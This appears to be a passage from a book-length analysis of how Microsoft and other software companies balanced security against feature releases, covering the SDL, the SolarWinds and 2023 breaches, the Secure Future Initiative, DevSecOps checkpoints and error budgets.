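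The security expert Bruce Schneier (2002), writing in *Crypto-Gram*, could not tell whether the memo was a real change or another marketing tactic. He recalled that a Microsoft vice president had recently said Windows XP was free of buffer overflows, a common flaw in which excess data spills into other parts of a program's memory. One then turned up in a feature that was on by default. Schneier credited Microsoft's change of course to the researchers who published flaws in its software, the analysts who acted on them and the growing calls to make software companies liable.

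In *Results, Not Resolutions* (Schneier on Security, 2002), Schneier and Adam Shostack also proposed ways to judge the company. They pointed out that progress on security is much harder to measure than speed or features, so they listed changes that outsiders could verify, such as installing few features by default, separating data from program code and publishing designs before using them. Shostack later joined Microsoft and wrote about its methods for finding threats.

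### The Windows security push

In the last week of January 2002, about four people trained roughly 8,500 Windows staff to write secure code, in ten sessions in a 950-seat room. On February 1, the staff stopped working on new features. They first worked out how an attacker might reach and damage each part of Windows, then reviewed the code, attacked it and looked for features they could turn off. A database recorded which developer had signed off on each file. Sample code had top priority because customers would copy it into their own programs.

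Some of the resulting changes were simple. Windows programs load shared files of code, and Windows used to look for these files in the program's working folder before the system's own folder, so an attacker who left a file with the right name in the working folder could get Windows to run it. Developers reversed the order. They also removed from the server version the feature that contained the embarrassing flaw in Windows XP, and they switched off or restricted more than 20 other services, including IIS. They would have preferred to remove some older features too, but kept them, turned off by default, because customers still depended on them.

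Managers expected the halt to take 30 days. That July, Gates told customers it had taken nearly twice as long and cost more than $100 million (Olavsrud (2002), in *Microsoft Spent $100M on Trustworthy Computing*). Later figures were higher. Microsoft (2003) said the halt involved more than 11,000 engineers and lasted ten weeks. MCP Magazine's *Viewpoint* (2003) reports that chief executive Steve Ballmer put the investment at $200 million when he launched Windows Server 2003. The teams for Office, the SQL Server database, the Exchange e-mail server and other products held their own halts of one to two months. Even by the lowest figures, safety work had changed both a major release and a budget.

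Lipner later described the push as chaotic, with his team only one step ahead of the developers. He said one of its biggest mistakes was trying to train developers as penetration testers, who find flaws by trying to break into a system, because most developers would never be good at it.

### Why one push was not enough

The push concentrated on products Microsoft had not yet released. Some of its changes reached Windows XP in its first service pack, a large free update, but customers generally had to buy a new version to get the full benefit. In August 2003, a worm called Blaster began attacking Windows XP and Windows 2000 through a flaw that Microsoft had patched only a month earlier. It could infect an unpatched computer without the user opening or clicking anything. Microsoft said it would change the default firewall settings on new copies of Windows XP (Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft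 to Change Windows XP Firewall Defaults in Wake of Blaster Worm* (2003)). Budd says that Blaster and Slammer, another 2003 worm, did more damage than the worms of 2001.

Microsoft then improved the security of products it had already sold. Windows XP Service Pack 2 included a rebuilt firewall, a security dashboard and protection against unwanted downloads. It was large enough to sell as a new version of Windows, but Jim Allchin, who led Windows development, decided to give it away, according to Thurrott's *Programming Windows*. Microsoft repeatedly missed its target dates before finishing the update in August 2004.

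Work on Service Pack 2 delayed other products. Microsoft had once talked of releasing Longhorn, the next version of Windows, in 2004. The date moved to 2005 and then to 2006, and the company attributed the last delay to moving developers onto Service Pack 2. MCP Magazine's *Springboard Upends the Microsoft Roadmap* (2004) reported that the first service pack for Windows Server 2003 slipped by more than a year for the same reason. Longhorn had other troubles, so security work may not explain all of its delay. Even so, these delays affected more products than the earlier security push, which had delayed Windows Server 2003. Like a team leaving the capability trap, Microsoft continued the security work even though its output fell.

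Delaying a release can also reduce security when the release is itself a safeguard, as happened with Service Pack 2. Microsoft postponed it from mid-2004 to late summer because of compatibility problems, and in the meantime another worm, Sasser, spread across the internet. In *Windows XP SP2*, Thurrott (2004) argued that an earlier release could have helped contain the worm.

### How the Security Development Lifecycle worked

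A company that halts development to look for flaws checks its code only once and finds many flaws late, after developers have built other code around them. Lipner's team wanted to spread the same work across the life of a product. In 2004, Ballmer approved the idea at a meeting that ended early, telling those present that they would do it and not discuss it anymore. The resulting process, the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL), became mandatory on July 1, 2004. It covered software that handled personal information, ran in organizations, or connected to a network. In March 2005, Michael Howard, who had helped train the Windows staff in 2002, told eWeek that this meant about 90% of the products Microsoft shipped. The exceptions included children's games that ran without a network.

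*The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) describes each stage. Engineers took security training every year, since few had learned to write secure code at university and attacks kept changing. When a team began planning a product, it asked the central security team for an advisor, called a "security buddy" at Microsoft. The advisor told the team which requirements it had to meet, stayed with the product until release and warned managers if the security work fell behind. A reviewer from outside the product team therefore learned of the design early, whereas NASA's separate safety groups often had not.

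In the design stage, the team measured the product's "attack surface", meaning everything an attacker could reach, and carried out threat modeling. For each component, it listed what needed protection, how someone could get to it, what could go wrong and how likely that was, and then chose countermeasures. For example, if a program opens pictures that arrive by e-mail, a malformed picture could make it run an attacker's code. The team might make the program check the size of every picture and block its access to other files, and testers would know to concentrate on malformed pictures. Members of the central team considered threat modeling the most valuable part of the SDL, though this was their opinion, not a measured result.

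While writing the code, developers followed rules that banned risky techniques, reviewed one another's work and ran tools that scanned for known types of mistake. They also used fuzzing, which means feeding a program malformed data to see whether it breaks. Once the product was complete enough for customers to try, the team held its own security push, with another round of reviews and tests that also covered code carried over from earlier versions.

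The last step before release was the final security review, which the central team carried out two to six months before the product was finished. Reviewers reexamined bugs that the product team had dismissed as harmless, checked whether attacks on similar software would work on the product and, for major products, tried to break in. If they found a pattern of flaws, Lipner and Howard wanted the product team to return to the stage that had missed them, instead of fixing only the flaws the review had found. After release, staff investigated each flaw that outsiders reported and used what they learned to improve the tools and training.

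### Who could refuse a release

A product had to pass the final security review before release. According to the 2012 version of Microsoft's *Phase 5* guidance, the security advisor controlled the review and had to certify that the product met the requirements. No product could pass with a known vulnerability, even one rated low. A team that couldn't meet some other requirement could ask for an exception, preferably long before the review. The advisor granted it only if the overall risk was tolerable, and the team had to record the problem and correct it in the next release.

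If the advisor and the team could not agree, the product could not ship. The team could then fix the problem or appeal to higher management. To appeal, the team wrote a report with the advisor describing the risk and the business reason for accepting it. The report typically went to the executive in charge of the business unit and the executive responsible for security across the company. A team that falsely claimed to have passed, or to be exempt, failed immediately, and both executives heard about it.

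The advisor had a veto that top managers could overrule. This was weaker than the authority the Columbia board wanted for NASA's technical experts, but someone outside the product team still controlled exceptions. The requirement to fix each problem in the next release also worked against the normalization of deviance.

It is much less clear how often the review stopped a product from shipping when holding it back was expensive. Lipner and Howard do not say how many products failed, how many exceptions advisors granted or how often executives overruled advisors. They do say that the first final review, for Windows Server 2003, significantly affected the product's default settings at release.

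After leaving Microsoft, Lipner credited the SDL's success to developers who accepted that security mattered and a central team that concentrated on helping them rather than measuring their compliance. He did not attribute it to strict enforcement, according to *Lessons Learned About Building Secure Software* (2019). The central team was deliberately small, and product teams remained responsible for security. This arrangement was close to what Rasmussen had recommended, with an outside reviewer added at the end.

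### Whether the software became more secure

Microsoft publishes a security bulletin when it fixes a flaw. Lipner and Howard counted the bulletins rated critical or important in the first year after the release of Windows 2000 and of Windows Server 2003. eWeek gives the totals as 62 and 24, a fall of 61%. Lipner and Howard also reported improvements in SQL Server and Exchange after their security pushes. The new version of IIS needed only one bulletin in two years. They called the results encouraging but thought it too early for conclusive claims.

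Windows Server 2003 came out more than a year before the SDL became mandatory, and its developers had used most but not all of the process. The figures therefore mainly test the 2002 push and the first final review. They provide little evidence about whether a permanent rule would work.

Changed default settings probably explain part of the fall. A flaw in a service that is switched off threatens fewer customers, so Microsoft may give it a lower rating, which would remove it from a count of critical and important bulletins. The single bulletin for IIS concerned a component that Windows did not install by default. Turning services off was one of the program's main aims, and it protected customers who never needed them. But the code itself may have improved by less than 61%, and customers who turned the services back on lost that part of the protection.

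The two systems may also have attracted different amounts of attention, and researchers find more flaws in software they study closely. New server software may have few users in its first year, but that was true of both systems, so newness alone can't explain the difference. The number of people looking for flaws, and the products they chose, could have changed between 2000 and 2003. Lipner himself said that the SDL had driven researchers to look elsewhere. The program deserves the credit if they left because flaws in Windows had become hard to find, but the count would have fallen without any improvement if they just found other products more interesting.

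Bulletins are also an imperfect measure, because one bulletin can cover several flaws. In 2003, Microsoft began publishing its fixes once a month, which may have encouraged it to combine them. But Howard also compared individual vulnerabilities and found 63% fewer critical or important ones in the first year of Windows Server 2003, according to Microsoft, so bundling explains little of the fall. Another problem is that Microsoft assigned the ratings itself, and it rated the Windows 2000 flaws retroactively because it had no formal rating system when that product came out.

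Howard reported that Windows Vista, code-named Longhorn, was on track for about half as many vulnerabilities as Windows XP Service Pack 2, although it contained more code. Critics objected that the analysis came from a Microsoft employee and that comparing counts across different systems was misleading. In *Building Security into Windows Vista and the Microsoft Culture*, Howard acknowledged that security was hard to measure but said that vulnerability counts were the only concrete measure available.

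Dan Kaminsky, an outside researcher, instead fuzzed several versions of Office. According to Lipner, he found almost 100 bugs in Office 2003 but only seven in Office 2010. Testing the versions directly avoids most of the problems with bulletins, because the result doesn't depend on who was looking or how Microsoft packaged its fixes. However, fuzzing was part of the SDL, so Microsoft's developers had probably already removed the kind of bug Kaminsky was looking for. Together, the results make it likely that Microsoft's software became considerably more secure. They don't show how much of the improvement came from the final review rather than from the training, the tools, the new defaults or the attention of top management.

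Unlike many safety programs, Microsoft's also had the advantage of a number that managers could improve, because outsiders could find flaws in its products, publish them and count the fixes. Holmstrom and Milgrom's problem of unmeasurable work was therefore less severe for software security than for preventing rare disasters.

### The breakup of the Trustworthy Computing group in 2014

In July 2014, Microsoft announced about 18,000 job cuts, the most in its history. The second round, that September, eliminated about 2,100 jobs, including an undisclosed number in the Trustworthy Computing group (Redmond Channel Partner's *Trustworthy Computing Group Gets Axe in Microsoft Layoffs* (2014)). Microsoft moved the group's remaining staff into its Cloud and Enterprise division and its legal department, which separated the security specialists from the privacy specialists.

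Scott Charney, who led the group, said that he had designed the reorganization himself and that it did not reflect any loss of commitment. In a statement from Microsoft (2014), he argued that the company had created its security processes for boxed products released every three years, but that it now ran constantly changing online services and faced attacks by governments. He expected the new structure to speed up decisions and bring his staff closer to the engineers building the cloud products. His team would keep its company-wide responsibility for the SDL.

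His argument about release cycles had some merit. Under the 2012 guidance, a final security review could take up to six weeks, which is impractical for a service that changes every day. Other companies were starting to build automated checks into the release process instead. Security specialists had also spread through Microsoft's product groups since 2002, so the company's expertise was no longer confined to the central group.

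The decision surprised many security experts. Threatpost thought the decision might help the specialists work more closely with engineers, or might cause many talented staff to leave. *How Reorganization Might Change Microsoft's Security Strategy* (Lemos, 2014) reported that some experts worried Microsoft was making security less of a priority. The layoffs made Charney's explanation harder to judge, because a company that only wanted to cut costs could have made the same changes and given the same reasons.

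The new reporting line was a more specific problem because the people who ran the SDL for all of Microsoft now worked for the division that built its cloud products, and they had to review services that division depended on for growth. The SDL remained mandatory, but the people who ran it had lost some of their independence. Several years later, a series of serious breaches forced Microsoft to make security its top priority again.

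## Microsoft from 2014 to 2026 and the return of security as a priority

In May 2024, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told employees to put security ahead of new features, much as Bill Gates had in 2002. By 2024, the SDL had been mandatory for almost 20 years. It was meant to find flaws in a product before release, but much of Microsoft's business was now running computer systems for customers. An old key or a forgotten account in those systems could let an intruder in, however carefully developers had checked the latest product. Former employees also say that pay and promotions depended on new features, so staff who found a dangerous flaw could struggle to get anyone to fix it.

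### Andrew Harris's warnings about a login flaw

Nadella took over in 2014 and staked the company's future on Azure, its cloud computing service, which was far behind Amazon's. Andrew Harris, a security specialist from the Defense Department, joined Microsoft that year. In 2024, the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica published his account of trying for several years to get Microsoft to deal with a flaw in one of its login programs.

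The program, Active Directory Federation Services (AD FS), ran on a customer's own servers. It let employees sign in once and then use nearly all their programs, including those in the cloud, by issuing digitally signed tokens that confirmed their identity. While investigating a 2016 break-in at a technology company, Harris found that an intruder who reached the AD FS server could copy its private signing key and forge a token for any user. Cloud services would accept the token, giving the intruder access to the customer's data there, and their logs would show what looked like normal use. In 2018, Harris and a colleague realized that a forged token would also bypass multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a texted code.

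Harris reported the flaw to the Microsoft Security Response Center, which decides whether the company needs to fix a reported flaw. The center declined to act because an attacker would first have to break into the customer's own server, which its staff regarded as the "security boundary", a term that had no formal definition at the time. Former employees told ProPublica that the center was short of staff, received hundreds or even thousands of reports a month, and looked for reasons not to fix flaws. Under the SDL's 2012 guidance, no product could pass its final review with a known vulnerability, but the center's decision meant this flaw did not count as one. NASA's managers had avoided a rule in much the same way when they declined to class a foam loss as an in-flight anomaly.

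Harris then suggested to the managers of the login products that Microsoft tell customers to turn off the single sign-on feature until it had a better fix. By his account, everyone agreed that the flaw was serious, but nobody else wanted to move quickly. A product manager told him that a public warning would alert attackers. Turning off the feature would also have caused trouble for federal employees, who had to log in with smart cards and needed the feature to use them with cloud services.

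The other objections were commercial. Harris recalled the manager describing the choice as "a business decision, not a technical one." The Pentagon was preparing to award a cloud contract worth billions of dollars, and Microsoft risked losing the contract if it upset the government. Single sign-on also gave Microsoft an advantage over its rival Okta, whose customers had to sign in twice.

The security company CyberArk published the attack method in 2017, and researchers at Mandiant, another security company, demonstrated it in 2019. Harris left Microsoft in August 2020. Four months later, the public learned of the SolarWinds attack, in which Russian hackers had broken into government agencies and companies, many of them through software from the company SolarWinds. The hackers used the login flaw to take data from several agencies, including the one that maintains US nuclear weapons. Microsoft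 then advised customers to turn off the single sign-on feature, as Harris had proposed three years earlier.

Harris now works for a competitor, CrowdStrike, and his account of the commercial reasons relies on his memory of conversations. However, three former colleagues remembered him describing the product group's refusal at the time, and Microsoft did not dispute his account. The company told ProPublica it had reviewed the issue several times and that its assessment matched the industry consensus. This has some support, since CyberArk's researchers said others in the field had been dismissive when CyberArk first described the attack. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, also told senators that the hackers had used the technique in only 15% of the 60 cases Microsoft had identified by then, so fixing it would not have stopped the whole campaign.

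Even if the managers' judgment was defensible, they had a conflict of interest, because their own product would have lost sales. The response center was not independent either, because the executive who oversaw it also ran Azure's cloud security division. The 2014 reorganization had the same weakness. Harris said that Microsoft had nothing like an inspector general he could have appealed to.

### The 2023 breach of government e-mail

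In May and June 2023, hackers linked to China read the e-mail of 22 organizations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to China. They took about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone. The Department of Homeland Security asked its Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and private experts, to investigate. The board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) concluded that the breach was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate".

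The hackers forged login tokens, as the Russians had done in the SolarWinds attack, but they used one of Microsoft's own signing keys. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts. A second flaw made the key work for business and government accounts too, so the hackers could get into essentially any mailbox on Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud e-mail service.

The State Department noticed the intrusion first, using a log that Microsoft supplied only to customers with a premium license. Microsoft examined 46 hypotheses about how the hackers had obtained the key, but still did not have an answer by the time the review ended. It published a probable explanation in September 2023 and soon realized it had no evidence that the key had leaked that way. It did not correct the post until March 2024, after repeated questions from the Review Board.

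### Failures of technology and failures of priority

The flaw that let a consumer key open government mailboxes was a technical mistake. Customers had asked for one place where their programs could look up the valid keys for both consumer and enterprise accounts. Microsoft provided it but did not properly update the code that programs used to tell the two kinds of key apart. The flaw was unknown before the attack, and a company that takes security seriously could make the same mistake.

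Microsoft had meant to retire the key in March 2021. Companies replace signing keys regularly so that a stolen one soon stops working. Microsoft had automated this for business accounts, but staff still replaced consumer keys by hand, and not often. After a major outage in 2021 linked to this manual work, Microsoft stopped replacing consumer keys altogether. It did not finish automating the process, and it had no alert for keys that were too old. Customers noticed the outage immediately, while the old key caused no visible trouble for about two years. The managers Repenning and Sterman studied skipped maintenance for the same reason.

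The Cyber Safety Review Board found that the key would not have been valid in 2023 if Microsoft had kept replacing its keys. Without the coding mistake, the hackers could not have reached any business or government customer. Microsoft also chose to charge a premium for security logs and to delay correcting its public explanation.

The Review Board also interviewed Microsoft's competitors, which gave it a comparison that the Columbia investigators mostly lacked. The comparison matters because it is risky to infer a company's culture from a single breach. After an attack in 2009, Google rebuilt its login system to keep a record of the tokens it issued wherever possible, so it could recognize forgeries. Amazon and Oracle used designs that limited what a thief could do with one stolen key. The competitors were describing their own practices, though, and an investigation of a breach at one of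 them might have found neglected work there too.

The Review Board quoted Gates's memo and concluded that Microsoft had drifted from it. It advised the company's leaders to consider holding back new features across its cloud services and other products until security improved substantially. Microsoft had disclosed in January 2024 that Russian hackers had broken into its corporate e-mail, and it later emerged that they had also reached some of its source code. In testimony prepared for Congress that June, Smith accepted responsibility for every issue in the Review Board's report, according to the public radio station WFDD.

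### The Secure Future Initiative

Microsoft announced the Secure Future Initiative in November 2023 and greatly expanded it after the Review Board's report. In *Prioritizing security above all else*, Nadella (2024) told employees to "do security" when it conflicted with another priority, even if that sometimes meant delaying new features or giving less support to old systems. In 2002, Windows developers kept some risky old features because customers still depended on them. Nadella's order at least allowed staff to make the opposite choice, though he did not order a general halt to feature work.

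Microsoft's *Security above all else* set out 28 goals in six areas, including logins, networks and the response to reported flaws. Many had a target of 100%. Several were direct responses to the Review Board, including replacing signing keys automatically, checking every login token against stored records, and keeping all security logs for at least two years.

The company also created deputy chief information security officers, who share responsibility for managing risk with the engineering teams. They report to Microsoft's senior leaders, a channel Harris had lacked. The senior leaders were to review progress every week and the board of directors every quarter. Microsoft did not mention a veto for the deputies in its announcement, whereas an SDL advisor could hold up a release until a senior executive overruled the decision.

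By 2025, Microsoft was reporting that the initiative occupied the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers. Over a full year, that would be about 16 times the work of the 2002 push, which involved about 11,000 engineers for ten weeks, or roughly 2,100 years of work. The commitment was very large even after generous allowance for three differences: the newer figure adds together part-time contributions, it may include work that staff would have done anyway, and Microsoft was a much larger company by then.

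### Recall as an early test

On May 20, 2024, 17 days after Nadella's order, Microsoft announced Recall, a Windows feature that saved a screenshot every few seconds so that users could later search for anything that had appeared on their screens. Microsoft planned to ship it on new computers on June 18, switched on by default. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont and others then found that Recall kept the text from these screenshots in a database that malicious software on the computer could easily read. A thief could have used the database to search a user's history for passwords, messages and bank details.

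On June 7, Microsoft said Recall would stay off unless the user turned it on, and users would have to prove their identity before searching it. Six days later, it removed the feature from the June launch. Recall did not reach the general public until April 2025, after developers redesigned how it protected its data.

Security concerns delayed a prominent feature by about ten months, which is good evidence that Nadella's order had some effect. But Microsoft changed its plans only after outsiders examined early copies and the press covered the story. The company announced the delay on the day Smith testified before Congress about the 2023 breach, when shipping an insecure feature would have been especially embarrassing. Developers had designed most of Recall before the order, so it is a better test of Microsoft's existing release reviews than of the new program. Those reviews had let a feature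 with an obvious weakness get within weeks of release.

### Pay and performance reviews

Former employees' accounts of Azure give some reason to think incentives matter. The employees told ProPublica that Microsoft rewarded product managers for releasing features that brought in money, and that nobody got promoted for fixing security bugs. This is what Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts when an employer rewards only the work it can easily count. Nadella promised to base part of senior leaders' pay on security, and Microsoft later extended the idea to all staff.

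Security first affected Nadella's own pay at his request. Fortune (2024) reported that he asked the directors to reduce his cash bonus because of the security failures, and they cut it from $10.66 million to $5.2 million. His total pay still rose from $48.5 million to $79.1 million that year, according to NBC Los Angeles, because most of it was in stock. The cut cost him about 6.5% of what he would otherwise have received.

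The following year, security had a fixed weight of 10% in Nadella's target cash bonus, according to Microsoft's 2025 proxy statement. His target bonus was $7.5 million, which put the security portion at $750,000. The directors scored him at 140 out of a possible 200 on security, where 100 meant on target, so that portion paid about $1.05 million. A score of zero would have reduced his total pay of $96.4 million by only about 1%.

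Nadella's stock awards were much larger, with a target value of $50 million, and the main performance measures that year all tracked revenue growth, in Azure, other cloud services, consumer services and Xbox. A serious breach could in theory reduce the value of his stock, but Microsoft's share price more than doubled in the three and a half years after the SolarWinds attack became public, so investors did not penalize the company much. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft says Stripe's Collison brings 'deep expertise in technology'*, reported that Nadella's pay for the next year fell by about 6% to $90.6 million, and that weaker Xbox revenue had reduced his cash bonus.

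The directors based the score of 140 on the size of the engineering effort, progress on the initiative's goals, cooperation with governments, and help for rural hospitals. Most of these are activities, and a chief executive can do all of them in a year when security gets worse. Scoring security by the number of breaches would also have problems, because serious breaches are rare, may stay hidden for years, and depend partly on luck. The money probably matters less than the attention that comes with it, because directors who have to score security must at least discuss it once a year.

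In the summer of 2024, Microsoft also made security a "core priority" for every employee. Under the staff memo in Thurrott's *Microsoft Asks All of Its Employees to Prioritize Security*, each person had to set a security goal and discuss progress with a manager. According to an internal document, the results would be a key input in deciding rewards. This requirement covered the engineers and product managers who make daily choices about features, whereas the rule for Nadella's bonus affected one person. Its weakness is that employees are judged by their own managers, who may still have launches to meet. Staff outside engineering may also find little to do except complete their training, although the goal was not meant to be a box-ticking exercise, according to the memo.

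Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) reported that engineers' sentiment about security had improved by nine points since early 2024. The result is encouraging, but employees knew what answer the company wanted, and similar surveys in other industries predict injuries only weakly. A more convincing test would compare the raises and promotions of people who fix flaws with those of people who ship features.

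### What Microsoft's progress figures measure

Microsoft's own reports show substantial progress on the initiative's goals.

| Measure | November 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-in that resists phishing | 99.6% of employees and devices | 99.97% of user and device pairs |
| Live passwords and keys left in code | 99.5% found and fixed | No figure in the summary |
| Unused apps removed | No figure in the summary | 1.4 million |
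| Resources closed to public access | No figure in the summary | More than 732,000 |
| Engineering effort | Equivalent of 35,000 full-time engineers | No figure in the summary |

The later figures come from Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026). Removing unused apps and closing public access are useful because both eliminate possible ways in for attackers. Microsoft had removed 730,000 apps by May 2024, so it kept up this tedious work for two more years. The two sign-in figures look like a large improvement but may not be comparable, because the first counts employees and devices and the second counts pairs of users and devices.

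A figure of 99.97% can still miss the account that matters, because it covers only the accounts a company counted and attackers look for ones it has forgotten. The Russian hackers who read Microsoft's corporate email got in through an old test account without multifactor authentication.

Microsoft also chooses which figures to publish. Its *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) lists three goals as having reached their target, three as nearly complete and twelve as having made significant progress. These total 18, but the 2024 announcement contained 28, so the summary leaves ten unaccounted for unless Microsoft has merged or dropped some. Neither summary says how many releases security staff delayed, how many exceptions they granted, or how long the response center takes to fix a serious flaw. Those figures would be better evidence of whether Microsoft would now respond differently to a warning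 like Harris's.

In July 2025, hackers broke into hundreds of organizations through flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. The victims again included the agency that maintains US nuclear weapons. A researcher had demonstrated the flaws at a hacking contest in May. Microsoft issued a patch on July 8, but it was incomplete and attackers found a way around it. The attack affected only servers that customers ran themselves. Most of the published measures concern Microsoft's own systems, so they could improve while these customers remained exposed.

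Two months later, the Dutch researcher Dirk-jan Mollema described a flaw in Entra ID, the system that manages logins for Microsoft's cloud customers. An old part of the system accepted certain tokens without properly checking which customer they came from, which could have let an attacker take control of almost any customer's account. The flaw closely resembled the coding mistake behind the 2023 breach and was still there nearly two years into the initiative. Harris had waited years for a response to a related flaw, but Microsoft fixed this one within days of Mollema's report and found no sign that anyone had exploited it.

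Outsiders are still better at finding individual flaws than at judging whether the whole program works. The Cyber Safety Review Board had recommended that a federal agency review the major cloud companies' security practices every year and publish the results. In January 2025, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the board's members before they had assessed Microsoft's reforms.

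## DevSecOps and security checks inside the release process

Microsoft's final security review could take up to six weeks, which was workable when a company released a product every few years. Many software companies now release changes several times a day and have moved most of their security checks into the automated process they use to write, test and release software, a practice known as DevSecOps. This replaces one large decision at the end of a project with many small ones, which a computer makes using rules that people set earlier. Pressure to ship then becomes pressure to loosen those rules. A manager can release a risky change without overruling a reviewer if someone has already set the relevant check to warn instead of block.

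### Why a review at the end of a project failed

A team that releases five times a day would put out 150 versions during a six-week review, so the reviewers would be approving software that customers had stopped using. The team could hold its changes and release them together, but a large batch is harder to test, and it is harder to tell which change caused a failure. About twenty years ago, the cost of late testing led companies besides Microsoft to start testing earlier, according to Black Duck's *BSIMM14 Report* (2023).

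Many companies kept a lighter form of late review, in which a committee or senior manager outside the team approved each change. Regulations commonly require approval by someone other than the author. DORA, a Google research group that surveys software professionals every year, found that outside approval hurt a team's delivery performance. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* reports no evidence that it led to fewer failed changes. Companies with formal outside approval were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers, according to Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*.

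These are correlations, and companies with fragile systems may be both slower and more inclined to require approval. A failed change in this research is also one that causes noticeable trouble, such as an outage, so the findings provide very little evidence about whether outside reviewers catch hidden security flaws.

### One code change, from the developer to the customer

Suppose a developer at an online shop adds a feature that lets customers attach a photo to a product review. The developer submits the change as a pull request, a proposal that colleagues and automated tools can examine before the code is added to the main program.

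The new code relies on a free library for resizing pictures. A dependency scan checks this library, and any others the code uses, against published lists of flaws. It finds a serious flaw, and the developer switches to a corrected version. The scan has to run again after release because researchers may later discover another flaw.

Next, a code analysis tool scans the program for risky patterns without running it. It flags that the shop saves each photo under a file name the customer chose, which could let an attacker overwrite another file. A secret detector then finds a storage password that the developer had pasted into the code while trying it out. The developer has to replace the password, not just delete it, because earlier copies of the code may still contain it. Automated tests then upload normal, oversized and damaged pictures, and a colleague reviews and approves the change.

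The shop still releases the feature in stages, a practice engineers call canarying, with perhaps 1% of customers getting it first. Monitoring software compares their errors with everyone else's and restores the previous version if failed uploads jump, a step called rollback. Google's *Embracing Risk* lists the size of the first group and the wait before a wider release among the things developers and reliability engineers typically argue about. Rollback can't recover data that a thief copied while the new version was running.

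The shop might set its rules like this:

| Check | Blocks the release | Only warns |
|---|---|---|
| Dependency scan | A severe known flaw with a fix available | A minor flaw, or one with no fix yet |
| Code analysis | A pattern that is almost always dangerous | A pattern that is often harmless |
| Secret detection | A working password or key | Text that merely resembles one |
| Tests | Failure of a required test | Failure of a test known to be unreliable |
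| Staged release and monitoring | Errors far above normal, which trigger a rollback | A small rise in errors, which alerts an engineer |

Companies differ in how far they let security checks block a release. The Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM) is a long-running study in which assessors interview companies about their security practices. It is now published by the security vendor Black Duck. Of the 130 companies in the 2023 edition, 118 had security checkpoints somewhere in their process, but only 71 enforced them on every project and tracked exceptions. At least 47 companies had checkpoints that a project could fail and still go ahead.

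Black Duck considers this a reasonable first step, because teams can learn the conditions before anyone enforces them. But a company under pressure may never start enforcing them. In the next edition, 72 of 121 companies enforced their checkpoints, according to the copy in SECURITM's *OWASP Building Security In Maturity Model*. The share rose from 55% to 60%, though the group of companies had changed. Only 11 of the 121 let automation make most of the decisions about moving software from one stage to the next.

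### Ignored warnings and flaws that companies knowingly release

False alarms are the main reason companies don't block every suspicious change. Suppose 20 of every 2,000 changes contain a serious flaw, and a scanner catches 18 of them but also flags 5% of the sound changes. It raises 117 alerts, of which 99 are false. A developer who checks ten alerts will typically find one or two real flaws, and after a few weeks may stop checking carefully, which engineers call alert fatigue. Making the scanner less sensitive reduces the fatigue but lets more real flaws through.

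Aikido's *2026 State of AI in Security & Development*, a survey of 450 security leaders, developers and security engineers, reports that false alarms and alert fatigue lead teams to bypass security controls. This is plausible, but Aikido sells security tools and has a commercial interest in the finding.

Companies also release software with flaws they know about. Black Duck describes the usual practice as fixing the worst defects and turning some of the others into requirements for the next release. This works only if developers then make those fixes, which are easy to postpone again in a capability trap. A formal sign-off at least keeps the decision visible. In the 2023 study, 77 of the 130 companies required a responsible person to accept the remaining risk before release, which can include unfixed critical flaws. That figure doesn't measure how many flaws people accepted or how long those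 flaws lasted.

### Security champions

Someone still has to judge what the automated checks find, and specialists are scarce. The 130 companies had about 3,600 people in their central security groups, or one for every 75 developers. More than half had also appointed security champions, about 7,500 in total, who are mostly developers with a security role in their own team. Champions run security tools, sort real flaws from false alarms, research difficult problems and make sure the team's software passes its checkpoints. Some volunteer, and managers assign others so that every development group has one.

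A security champion learns about a design early but also has features to finish, and usually reports to the manager who wants them. If the champion spends one day a week on security and a launch is running late, the manager can take that day back for feature work. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts that the champion will put features ahead of security whenever the champion's raise depends on features.

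Security champions may also find it awkward to tell close colleagues that their work isn't ready, especially if they can't block its release. A company could set aside part of a champion's hours for security work and give the central security group a say in the champion's performance review.

Companies with security champions scored 25% higher on average in the 2023 study. The score counts security practices, including the use of champions. Companies that take security seriously are also likely to adopt champions along with many other practices, so the difference is weak evidence that champions improve security.

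In the same study, Black Duck reports that economic conditions led companies to cut back on expensive expert work that is hard to automate. The number of companies that kept a list of the most likely attacks fell by 31%, and the number that worked out how particular attackers might abuse their software fell by 25%. Several kinds of automated checking grew over the same period. Automated checks seem to be less vulnerable to cuts than work that needs an expert's judgment.

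### How an error budget works

Google's error budget deals with the conflict between releasing features and keeping services reliable. Google judged its product developers largely on speed, which gave them reason to release often, while its site reliability engineers, who keep services running, were judged on reliability and had reason to resist changes. Each side also knew things the other didn't. Google acknowledges that without an agreed measure, the balance between features and reliability might depend on who negotiated better.

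With an error budget, the two sides agree on a target before any dispute arises. A service that must work 99.9% of the time may fail 0.1% of the time. Over 30 days this allows

30 × 24 × 60 × 0.001 = 43.2 minutes

of complete failure. As long as some of the budget remains, developers can release new features. Once they have spent it, feature releases stop. Thurgood (2018), in *Example Error Budget Policy*, gives a version of the rule for a game service. It halts all changes except security fixes and repairs to the most urgent problems until the service is back within its target, measured over four weeks.

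Here is how the rule might work with a 30-day window:

| Day | Event | Change in budget (minutes) | Budget left (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A bad release stops the service for 15 minutes | −15 | 28.2 |
| 12 | A quarter of requests fail for 40 minutes | −10 | 18.2 |
| 20 | Another bad release stops the service for 22 minutes | −22 | −3.8 |
| 34 | The failure on day 4 is now more than 30 days old | +15 | 11.2 |

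The failures stop feature releases for two weeks, from day 20 to day 34. Thurgood's policy also requires a written analysis and at least one highest-priority repair for any incident that uses more than 20% of the budget. That threshold would be 8.6 minutes here, and all three incidents exceed it.

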